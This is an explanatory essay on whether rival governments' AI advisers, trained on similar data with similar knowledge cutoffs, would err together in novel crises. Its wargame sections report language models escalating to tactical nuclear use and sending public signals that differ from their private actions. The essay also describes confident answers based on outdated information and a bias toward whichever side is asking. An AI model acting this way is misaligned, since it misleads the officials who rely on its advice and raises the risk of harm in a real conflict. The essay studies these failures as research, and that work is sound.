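# Shared knowledge cutoffs and novel crises: would rival states' AI advisers fail together?

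## Knowledge cutoffs, new situations and the question of shared failure

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting which fragment of text comes next. Developers start with a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are called weights, and run trillions of fragments of text through it. After each prediction, they change the weights to make the correct next fragment slightly more likely. Much of the text comes from the public web. DeepSeek, for instance, trained its V4 model on public internet pages and data licensed from other companies. After this pretraining, developers train the model on sample conversations and graded answers to follow instructions. Then they freeze the weights and release the model.

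Everything the model has learned about the world is stored in those frozen weights, and none of it is newer than the training text. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which that text contains little or nothing. For anything later, the model can only guess or use live information, such as search results, news or intelligence reports supplied with the question.

Governments have begun to give officials AI tools. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of American intelligence analysts used Osiris, a CIA chatbot that summarizes openly available material. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a planning tool for American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army had turned an early version of Llama, a freely downloadable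 model from the American company Meta, into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a system at Xi'an Technological University that runs on a DeepSeek model and, according to its builders, works through 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The Chinese cases come from researchers' own accounts, which are weak evidence of what commanders use.

An "AI adviser" is any language model, with whatever tools and data feeds it has, that officials consult for assessments or recommendations. Two rival governments may consult advisers trained on much the same public record, up to roughly the same date. If a crisis arises that is unlike anything in either model's training data, do both governments get bad advice at the same time, and is it bad in the same way?

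### Why a model's knowledge stops, and where

Retraining a leading model from scratch costs too much to do every month. A cheaper option is to continue pretraining a finished model on newer text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tried this on six small open-weight models, using only web pages from after each model's cutoff, and then quizzed the models on daily news. The new material mostly did not overwrite old knowledge, which is the older worry about this method, and average scores on thirteen general tests moved by no more than 0.01.

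The gains were modest too. On questions about events after the cutoff, the score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.043 on average and by 0.09 at best, and one model got slightly worse. On true-or-false questions about those events, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25% and from right to wrong on 13%. The training pages had been filtered for educational content, so training on news might work better, and results from models this small are weak evidence about frontier models. Still, a ministry that tries to update an old model cheaply is unlikely to bring it fully up to date.

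Developers differ in how openly they publish their cutoffs. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives one date for the whole current line-up, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives an exact day, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) card gives two dates for a single model. Chinese developers tend to publish less. Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3, on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, lists the parameter count, number of layers and dozens of benchmark scores, but no cutoff. NVIDIA notes that the card does not disclose the pretraining datasets either. The best available dates for Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax come from an independent guide, *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), which collected them from text that the developers build into their software.

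| Model | Developer | Stated knowledge cutoff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | April 30, 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google (US) | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains | Google DeepMind |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | None on the model card | Hugging Face |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Alibaba (China) | No cutoff page; "2026" in a built-in prompt | *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* |
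| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax (China) | January 2026, in a built-in template | *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* |

A new release may have the same knowledge cutoff as the model before it. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on July 21, 2026, 3.7 on August 13 and 3.8 on September 2. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* cards list the same March 2026 cutoff as the card for 3.8, so a customer who upgraded twice that summer got no newer knowledge. The delay between cutoff and release also varies widely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* came out on September 1 with data up to June. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out in May 2026, sixteen months after its January 2025 cutoff.

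The stated cutoff doesn't fully describe what a model knows, because the model may know a subject well up to one date and patchily for a year or more after it. The first date is its effective cutoff for that subject. Google openly acknowledges this by giving two dates. Anthropic publishes a "reliable" cutoff beside the training-data cutoff, and the independent guide lists these as August 2025 and January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

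Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, measured models' knowledge cutoffs by questioning them about dated news events. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and manually selected the 1,713 whose answers were too unpredictable to guess beforehand. One typical question was on what date the actor Adan Canto died. They put all 1,713 questions to every model, with instructions to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, in good agreement with two human graders. An algorithm then searched the scores, in date order, for points where the average shifted.

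xAI's Grok-4 produced the textbook picture, with scores near 1.7 until late 2024 and then a collapse. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a staircase. It averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from there to December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025 matches the bottom step and gives no hint of the one above it. OpenAI declared July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, but its scores fell away in September 2023.

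Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model can have several partial cutoffs because it was trained in separate rounds. That may be right for some of the cutoffs, but in the team's own results, at least eleven models from nine developers, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, have a step dated February 19 or February 26, 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have switched datasets within a week of each other, so the steps more likely have a common cause. The questions may get harder at that point, or the web may hold less text about later events, since people go on writing about an event for years. If the web is the cause, rival advisers would all know less about those events because the public record contains less about them.

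Outside measurement is sometimes the only evidence of a Chinese model's knowledge cutoff. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 without publishing a cutoff. Its benchmark scores dropped for material from July 2024, so it was about thirteen months out of date at release. For Kimi K2, the benchmark team found a vendor cutoff of July 2025, but the model's scores dropped for material from January 2025. Asking the models does not settle the cutoff date either. Kimi K2 gave April 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 gave October 2023, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its measured cutoff.

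What a model does past its cutoff matters as much as where the cutoff lies. After its last step Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions. GPT-OSS-120B declined 32% and had a go at the rest. A refusal does little harm, because the official at least learns that there is a gap. (It can also mislead the benchmark a little, since developers sometimes train a model to decline questions that its weights could answer.)

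The harmful case is a confident answer based on outdated information. Pęzik and colleagues found an example when they asked Llama 3.1 70B about lead in factory workers' blood. The model relied on an outdated and laxer American standard, missed a European limit from February 2024, and expressed no uncertainty. Such errors are hard to notice when, as here, the question does not seem to be about recent news. An official who asks how long a rival's fuel reserves would last may not notice that the answer depends on a pipeline that opened last month.

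### Recent events, new weapons and situations without precedent

A crisis can be new to an AI adviser in ways that call for quite different remedies.

A crisis can depend on an event that happened after the model's cutoff, such as a coup or a treaty. The event may be ordinary. For example, an election held on schedule three months after the cutoff is unknown to the model, but it resembles hundreds of elections in the training data. It is therefore not "out of distribution", meaning unlike the cases the model was trained on. In principle, one accurate page of news can supply the missing information.

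A novel crisis can involve a new weapon that its developers have kept secret, so a news search finds nothing about it. A report helps only as far as somebody has found something out. The two advisers may also have unequal information, because the government that built the weapon can give its adviser its own test results, while the rival government has only what its spies could get.

Or the situation may be unprecedented, like an exchange of nuclear strikes between two states. An adviser could learn from reports where the warheads fell and which commanders could still be reached, but no amount of reporting could supply an earlier case from which to judge what the surviving leaders would do next.

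A later cutoff reliably helps only with recent events. A model trained on data through May has more information about April than one whose data stops in January, but neither was trained on reports of a secret missile, and there is no history of nuclear exchanges for either to learn from. If the worry is about situations without precedent, it makes little difference whether two advisers share a cutoff date, because even with cutoffs years apart, both would lack the same precedents.

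Real crises will usually mix these kinds of novelty. A government might use an unknown weapon, in a war that began after the cutoff, against an opponent that nobody has attacked in that way. It helps to know which kind of novelty caused each wrong answer, because giving an AI adviser recent news will not supply a missing precedent.

### The shared blind period

If adviser A's training data ends in January and adviser B's ends in May, an event in March is missing only from A's data. This gives B's government an advantage if the event matters. An event in June is missing from both because it falls in a shared blind period, the time after both advisers' cutoffs.

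A shared blind period starts when an event happens after both sides' cutoffs, and it ends when either side installs a model with training data from after the event. If an event happens on June 10, for example, B's government might install a newer model in August whose data also ends in May, as with the Gemini upgrades of summer 2026, so both sides are still blind. In October, A's government installs a model with data up to July. The shared blind period has then lasted about four months, and only B is still blind. The relevant cutoff is the effective one, because a model with only a handful of articles about June in its training data may recognize the event's name and get everything else about it wrong.

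Going by the dates in the table, an event in March 2026 would fall after MiniMax M3's cutoff but before Claude Fable 5.2's, and an event in July 2026 would fall after both. Nobody outside Moonshot can make this comparison for Kimi K3 from the published dates, but anyone can download the model and measure its cutoff by asking it questions about events with known dates. However, a public model is only a rough guide to the version a ministry runs, which may well be older because clearing software for a classified network takes a long time.

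Many crises last days or weeks, and even Claude Fable 5.1 reached customers at least two months after its training data ended. A crisis will therefore almost always happen after both advisers' data ends, even if their cutoffs differ. The difference affects which adviser knows about the months leading up to the crisis. As the crisis unfolds, both depend on live information and any general lessons they learned from older cases.

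### What it would mean to fail together

Two AI advisers can both lack information about an event without both being wrong about it. Whether they would fail together is several questions, and evidence on one is often wrongly treated as evidence on another.

Does each adviser fail? An adviser might handle a new crisis perfectly well by analogy with old ones, or admit that it cannot tell.

Separate accuracy figures for two advisers don't show how often they have a coincident failure, meaning that both are wrong on the same case. Suppose each adviser gets one assessment in five wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). If they are always wrong on the same cases, both are wrong in 20%, which is five times as often.

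The usual way to tell whether two advisers' probability forecasts err in the same direction is to compare their signed errors. The signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose adviser A gives an 80% chance of a ceasefire within a month, adviser B gives 70%, and no ceasefire comes. Their errors are +0.8 and +0.7. On a single yes-or-no question, however, the signs of the errors always match, because forecasts can miss in only one direction. If no ceasefire comes, every forecast above zero is too high. Direction becomes informative over many questions, or when the forecasts are of quantities. If a war lasts six months, one adviser may have expected two weeks and the other three years, so one forecast is too short and the other too long.

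Even then, "the same direction" can mean different things.

Both advisers may make the same error, for instance predicting that the war will be short. Such shared errors are more likely when an event is missing from both models' training data, because a model without information about a change will probably answer as if nothing had changed, and both would then rely on the same outdated facts.

Both advisers may give the same bad recommendation, such as to mobilize at once, even if they hold different beliefs. One may expect an attack, while the other thinks a show of force will be easy and safe. Advisers that share a belief can also give different recommendations. If both expect a short war that A's side wins, it is sensible to advise A's government to stand firm and B's to settle.

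Or both advisers may have the same bias toward whoever is asking. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, so that A's true chance of winning is 50%, and each adviser adds 20 points to its own government's chances. Then A's government hears that A has a 70% chance of winning, and B's government hears that B has a 70% chance. The shared flaw gives the two governments opposite beliefs and makes each 20 points too confident in itself. Anyone who compared the advisers' forecasts of a victory for A would miss this, because the forecasts are 70% and 30%, which average to the correct 50%, and the errors would seem to cancel.

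Testers can detect a false belief that both models share by asking them the same neutrally worded question. They have to ask the question twice, once as each government would ask it, to detect the bias toward the asker.

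## The view that rival advisers fail together

The view that rival governments' advisers would fail together in a new crisis depends on three claims. The first is that hard cases cause different advisers to err at once, which is a mathematical result supported by experiments. The second is that neural networks drift toward a default answer when a case is strange, which researchers have measured, though mostly in image classifiers. The third, that the public record of war biases this default toward escalation, is a conjecture. The first claim has by far the best support, but it has no bearing on whether the advisers would be wrong in the same direction.

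### Hard cases are hard for everyone

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they began to use software to control aircraft. A spare copy of a program has the same hidden mistakes as the original, so it doesn't protect against them. One remedy, called N-version programming, is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the result that most of the programs produce. The Airbus A310 used a two-program variant for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed. The method achieves the intended reliability only if the programs fail independently.

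Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program, a simplified missile defense system, read simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen conditions (for example, whether some of the echoes fit inside a circle of a given size) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

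Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

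The common faults turned up at both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain them. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Knight and Leveson didn't attribute the faults to the specification either. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes the one-off mistakes and leaves those that many people make. If the testing explanation is right, AI advisers could have the same problem, since developers also test their models heavily before release.

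The experiment used one problem, and the programs were at most 1,004 lines long. Supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The agents ran models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, among others, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more of the 48 failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

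Using a different company's agent helped surprisingly little. Among faulty programs, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents (55%). The circle mistake probably accounts for most of these matches, so they aren't independent evidence. The models' training data also overlaps, so the repeat experiment can't show whether the programs failed together because the task was hard or because the models had learned the same bad habit. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three.

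Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separate work does not lead to independent failures. For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. This is the difficulty function. For AI advisers, it is the probability that a randomly chosen adviser fails on case x. Now choose two advisers separately. On any given case, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because nothing connects them. Averaged over all cases, this gives:

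P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence predicts the squared average alone. The variance comes on top, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time. But both come up tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because they share the condition.

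With crises the gap can be much larger. Suppose that 95% of the cases officials bring to their advisers are routine, and each adviser fails on 2% of these. The other 5% are novel, and each adviser fails on 60% of those. (The numbers are invented.)

| Cases | Share of all cases | One given adviser fails | Both fail | Joint failures per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 2% | 0.04% | 4 |
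| Novel | 5% | 60% | 36% | 180 |
| All | 100% | 4.9% | 1.84% | 184 |

The average failure rate is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.049. If the advisers failed independently, the joint failure rate would be 0.049 squared, or 0.0024, which is 24 joint failures in 10,000 cases. The variance in failure rate across cases adds 0.0160, so the true rate is 0.0184, or 184 joint failures. Novel cases make up 5% of the total but 98% of the joint failures. If A's adviser fails on a case, the chance that B's adviser also fails on it is 37.5%, compared with 4.9% for a case picked at random.

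An adviser like this is right 95% of the time, and a government could easily find that record reassuring. Asking more advisers doesn't help with novel cases. A majority vote of three lowers the failure rate on routine cases from 2% to about 0.1%, but raises it on novel cases from 60% to 65%, and a vote of 21 raises it to 83%. When each adviser is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee plotted the same effect for inputs on which 60% of programs fail.

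Under the formula, two advisers with no training data in common would still fail together more often than if their failures were independent, as long as both found the same cases hard. The size of this effect depends on how much harder novel cases are, which the theorem doesn't specify. Shared data could make joint failures even more common, because it can give both advisers the same mistaken belief.

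The formula also doesn't show whether advisers that fail together err in the same direction. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing if any of its 241 output values was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same input with different wrong answers. In the invented example, both advisers fail on 36% of novel cases and exactly one fails on 48%, so disagreement is more common than joint failure. An official who could see both answers would often have a warning that something was wrong, but rival governments don't show each other their advisers' assessments.

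Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. Programs built by different methods may find different inputs hard, so each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions takes the place of the variance:

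P(both fail) = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

A covariance can be negative, so two advisers could in theory fail together less often than independent ones.

That is hard to achieve. Suppose half of the novel cases involve new weapons and half are situations without precedent. A's adviser fails on 90% of the new-weapon cases and 30% of the unprecedented ones, and B's adviser has the opposite pattern. Each adviser still fails on 4.9% of all cases. They now fail together 139 times in 10,000, down from 184 but still almost six times as often as they would if their failures were independent. They would have to specialize almost completely to fail together less often than independent advisers. If each always failed on a different kind of novel case and did as well on the other kind as on routine cases, they would fail together 14 times in 10,000, compared with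 20 if their failures were independent.

Rival language models probably don't specialize like that. Developers in both countries use much the same training methods and much of the same web text. The models will still do poorly on somewhat different cases, because they differ in language, licensed data and how their answers were graded. A simulation of supply lines, or a person who has lived in the rival's capital for ten years, would probably add more variety than a second language model.

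It is hard to tell how much of language models' agreement is due only to the difficulty of the questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared once they allowed for some questions being harder than others. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so questions about anything none of the models knew would also count as difficult.

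### Drift toward a default answer

For two advisers to be wrong in the same direction, something has to push both of them that way. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like their training data, networks' predictions often drifted toward a constant answer that hardly depended on the input. Neural networks had usually been thought to behave erratically on such inputs, which would scatter their errors.

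This default was usually close to what Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution, the single answer that would score best across the training data if the network couldn't see the input. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, that answer is roughly a 10% chance for each digit. As Kang and colleagues rotated pictures of a 6 further, the network's predictions moved toward that even spread.

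Kang and colleagues base their explanation on how a signal passes through a network. Each layer multiplies the incoming signal by its weights, then adds learned constants that are the same for every input. The weights respond strongly to patterns like those in the training data. A strange input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants largely determine the output. On their own, the constants produced something close to the optimal constant solution. Kang and colleagues observed the shrinking signal in image networks and proved a version of the result for a simplified kind of network.

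The drift appeared across eight datasets, but only one was text. It contained Amazon reviews classified by DistilBERT, which is tiny by the standards of today's language models. There were also exceptions, such as images altered to fool the network. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict when the drift will happen or how far it will go.

Even if language models drift in this way, the default may be harmless. Kang and colleagues trained networks for a task in which a correct label scored 1 point, a wrong label −4 and declining to answer 0. One network learned to predict the score for each option. Its default was an expected score of −3.5 for every label and 0 for declining, so it declined more often as the images became stranger. Another network learned only to pick the right label. Declining had never been the right answer in its training, so it kept guessing however strange the images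 became.

In the tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined nearly every question about events after its last measured cutoff, while GPT-OSS-120B attempted most of them. Two governments' advisers could differ in the same way in a new crisis, with one declining to answer and the other giving a confident guess. This difference comes from how the developers trained the models, and it can exist even if the models learned from the same public record.

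If the advisers' defaults coincide, their errors have the same sign in each crisis, but this doesn't necessarily give them a lasting bias. Suppose that one in ten of the crises in the public record led to war, and that two advisers face a crisis so strange that both fall back on 10%. If war comes, both have a signed error of −0.9. If it doesn't, both have an error of +0.1. Over many novel crises these errors cancel out, provided that one in ten of them leads to war. The advisers share a lasting bias only if novel crises end differently from those in the record, or if the record misrepresents how crises end.

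The experiments also differ from a novel crisis because they changed the inputs but not the rule for labeling them, so a rotated 6 was still a 6. A novel crisis may reach an adviser in ordinary sentences about missiles and ministers, even though leaders will react differently than they did in past crises. Nothing in those sentences would make the signal shrink, so the adviser might confidently treat the crisis as a repeat of a famous one. Two advisers could well pick the same famous crisis, because they learned from many of the same histories, but the drift that Kang and colleagues measured is not evidence that they would.

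### What people write about war

The argument that advisers would share a bias toward escalation began with wargames. In 2024, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had language models run eight nations in a simulation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that all five models escalated in some form, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, later told Politico, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." She added that nobody really knows why.

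According to The Decoder, a news site that reported the interview, her team favors the explanation that people write much more about conflicts that escalate than about those that don't, so a model sees few examples of a crisis winding down. The site cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as a neglected peaceful ending, which is a strange choice because few crises have been written about more. The argument works better for disputes that ended so quietly that hardly anybody wrote about them.

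Suppose a written record covers twenty crises, two of which became wars, and contains fifty times as much text about each war as about each crisis that ended peacefully. The chance of a crisis becoming a war was 10%, but about 85% of the text is about wars. Language models don't simply count pages, so a model wouldn't necessarily estimate the risk at 85%. But if models' default answers even partly follow the amount of text, two models trained on this record would both overestimate the risk of war.

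*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) applies the idea to nuclear weapons. Classic writers on nuclear strategy, such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, wrote about threats, commitment and resolve. There is much less work on how to stop a war after limited use of nuclear weapons, or on how to accept defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear exchange.

Governments add to the imbalance. To deter an enemy, they have to sound willing to use nuclear weapons, so their public statements overstate how willing they are. Officials express their doubts in private, where developers cannot collect them. Panda and Reddie call their explanation plausible but uncertain.

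This would matter a lot for rival advisers, because anyone can train a model on Schelling or published nuclear doctrine. Both governments' advisers could then learn the same exaggerated picture of how readily leaders use nuclear weapons. But the bias need not be equally strong in both. A model trained on more Chinese text, for instance, might have learned from strategists with different habits.

The public record may also mislead by leaving things out. Matlin and Riedl's *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) lists "failure of strategic imagination" among five ways in which wargames that rely on language models can go wrong, though this is an argument, not a measurement. By extension, two advisers with similar training might both overlook the same unfamiliar move. Neither would propose it, so it would have to come from a person or an accident, and both governments would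 be unprepared for it.

More recent wargames give the escalation hypothesis some support. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three leading models of the time played 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. According to Panda and Reddie, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Payne thinks the models' strategic reasoning probably comes from human writing, including the literature on strategy. But he also found that the models differed substantially. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was patient in open-ended games but vulnerable to nuclear gambles in games with a deadline. If rival advisers vary this much with the situation, training them on the same text doesn't guarantee that they will give the same advice.

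In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a quite different result. Their game had two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. In the first version there were nuclear demonstrations but no war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides still backed down. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

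League and Dawson suggest that the goal in the game, rather than the model's disposition, causes the escalation. But they ran each version only a few times, which they say is not enough to separate the two explanations. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since Payne's players had set goals and chose their moves from a menu. Either difference could explain the calmer play. In some wargames a language model also referees, deciding what each move leads to, and Matlin and Riedl warn that the referee can cause escalation too.

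A fair test would use the same models and the same crisis, vary the goal, the menu and the referee one at a time, and repeat each version many times. Even that would not directly test the explanation about training data. A direct test would train two models that differ only in that one sees far more writing on how crises end peacefully, then check whether that model escalates less.

The answer would change what governments should do. If the cause is the public record, both advisers will have the bias in every crisis, and officials can do little except correct for it. If League and Dawson's suspicion is right, two advisers might both recommend escalation because both governments had asked them how to win.

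## The view that their errors scatter

Two advisers can learn from the same record and still give different answers to a question the record doesn't settle. On this view, training makes models agree only about the kinds of cases it covers. In a novel crisis, each adviser's answer would depend on chance differences in training, so rival governments would get different kinds of bad advice.

### What the training data leaves open

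D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data. Developers normally test a model on held-back examples of the same kind as its training data. This test can't tell such models apart, even if they would behave quite differently on unfamiliar data. The model a developer gets depends on accidents, such as the network's random starting weights.

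Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard forecasting model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that a person stays infectious. While almost nobody has caught the disease yet, cases grow at a daily rate of:

β − 1/D

We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. A growth rate of 0.1 fits both β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2. About 15% of the population is infected at the peak under the first pair, and about 1.5% under the second. If the true peak is 5%, the first forecast is far too high and the second far too low, although both matched the early case counts. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the computer started its search, and two of their forecasts had peaks orders of magnitude apart.

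Real data gave a similar result. The team built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes, each using a different selection of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The models were about equally accurate for people from the mainly British population they were trained on. For people outside that population, accuracy varied far more, and a model's accuracy on the first group poorly predicted its accuracy on the second (rank correlation 0.135). D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records.

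Those models were tiny compared with today's AI advisers. But many of them differed only in a random seed, and rival advisers differ in much more than that.

The same paper describes a kind of failure that does not scatter. A network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ink was a good clue in the training photographs, so any network trained on them would probably use it, and would then do badly on unmarked skin.

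The ink example suggests that each view is right about a different kind of question. If the public record is misleading, for instance because it contains too much about crises that escalated, advisers will tend to learn the same mistake. Their answers scatter when the record contains nothing useful on a question, because the answers then depend on accidents of training. A real crisis will probably raise both kinds of question, and an official can't easily tell which kind a given question is.

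### Disagreement as a warning

Engineers make use of scatter by training several copies of a network from different random starting points, called a deep ensemble, and comparing their answers. Training pulls the copies toward the same answer on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, so a wide spread suggests that the input is unlike the training data. Averaging the copies then makes the combined answer less confident. D'Amour and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles are effective both at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at lowering confidence on them.

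Agreement is much weaker evidence that an input is familiar. Networks that have all learned to respond to ink also agree with each other. So would networks that had all drifted to the same default answer, as Kang and colleagues observed with very strange images. Both findings could be true if networks' answers scatter when an input is somewhat strange and agree again when it is extremely strange, but this is a guess.

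An easier check on a language model is to ask it the same question several times. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) cites two studies in which inconsistent answers helped to identify facts that a model had invented. A model that doesn't know the answer tends to make up a new one each time. The check should work less well for outdated facts. A model trained before a safety limit changed, like the model that gave the wrong standard for lead in workers' blood, may well give the old limit every time.

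A government can also consult several models, including open-weight ones from its rival. If the models disagree widely, officials have a reason to distrust all of them, but officials learn little from agreement because models from different developers can make the same mistake, as Ron and colleagues found in the models they tested.

### Three models in a simulated nuclear crisis

The best evidence that leading models behave differently in a crisis comes from Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*. Each game had two fictional nuclear powers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces and a leader willing to take risks. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw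 them only as verbal descriptions. Payne's scale gave the first use of tactical nuclear weapons 450 points and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could simply react to the other's move. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that side. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline.

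| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic strikes | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecast of the opponent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 100% | 33% | 6 points too high |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 25% | 38% | 55 points too high |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0% | 75% | 43 points too low |

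In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) describes "Three models, three very different approaches." At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once the crisis turned nuclear it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini's matched only half the time, and it was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. In a scenario about an alliance's credibility, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. When Claude and Gemini played the same scenario, the game escalated to threats of strategic strikes and ended in 16 turns.

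The last column of the table is the most relevant to shared errors. GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to be more restrained than they were, while Gemini expected its opponents to be more aggressive than they were. If one government used GPT-5.2 as an adviser and its rival used Gemini, they would misjudge each other in opposite directions.

However, some of the difference may come from the opponents the models were forecasting. GPT-5.2 faced Claude, which often did more than it signaled, while Gemini faced GPT-5.2, which usually held back when there was no deadline. A cleaner test would stop a game halfway, show all three models the same position and ask each for the next move.

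The models in Payne's games may have differed simply because they have different dispositions, which affect their choices in familiar and new situations alike. The games were loosely based on the Cold War, which the models' training data covers at length. OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models also differed in an earlier experiment, in which Payne and a colleague had them play the prisoner's dilemma, one of the most written-about games in social science. Payne's results therefore don't show that models agree on familiar crises and diverge on unfamiliar ones.

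A stable disposition would at least let a government test its adviser and correct for what it found. But GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. A ministry that had tested it only without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious. (Payne tied the deadlines to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.)

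### One model, many recommendations

Two governments could get different advice even from the same model. Shrivastava and colleagues gave five models, among them GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Each model recommended a course of action to the president in its own words. The team collected 20 answers at a time and scored how much each pair differed in meaning, with 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. For comparison, replacing words with synonyms scored 0.08, and changing a text's meaning scored 0.37.

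All five models' answers varied much more than rewording alone would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Even with the randomness in the models' answers set to zero, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning altered their recommendations, and for most models it could alter them more than the randomness had.

These models are now old, and the study compared each model with itself, not with the others. The score also doesn't measure direction, so two plans could score as very different and be equally aggressive. Still, if an adviser gives one government a different plan each time, a rival's adviser is unlikely to match it by chance. Officials who ask twenty times and take the most common answer would remove much of this randomness, but not any error the two advisers share.

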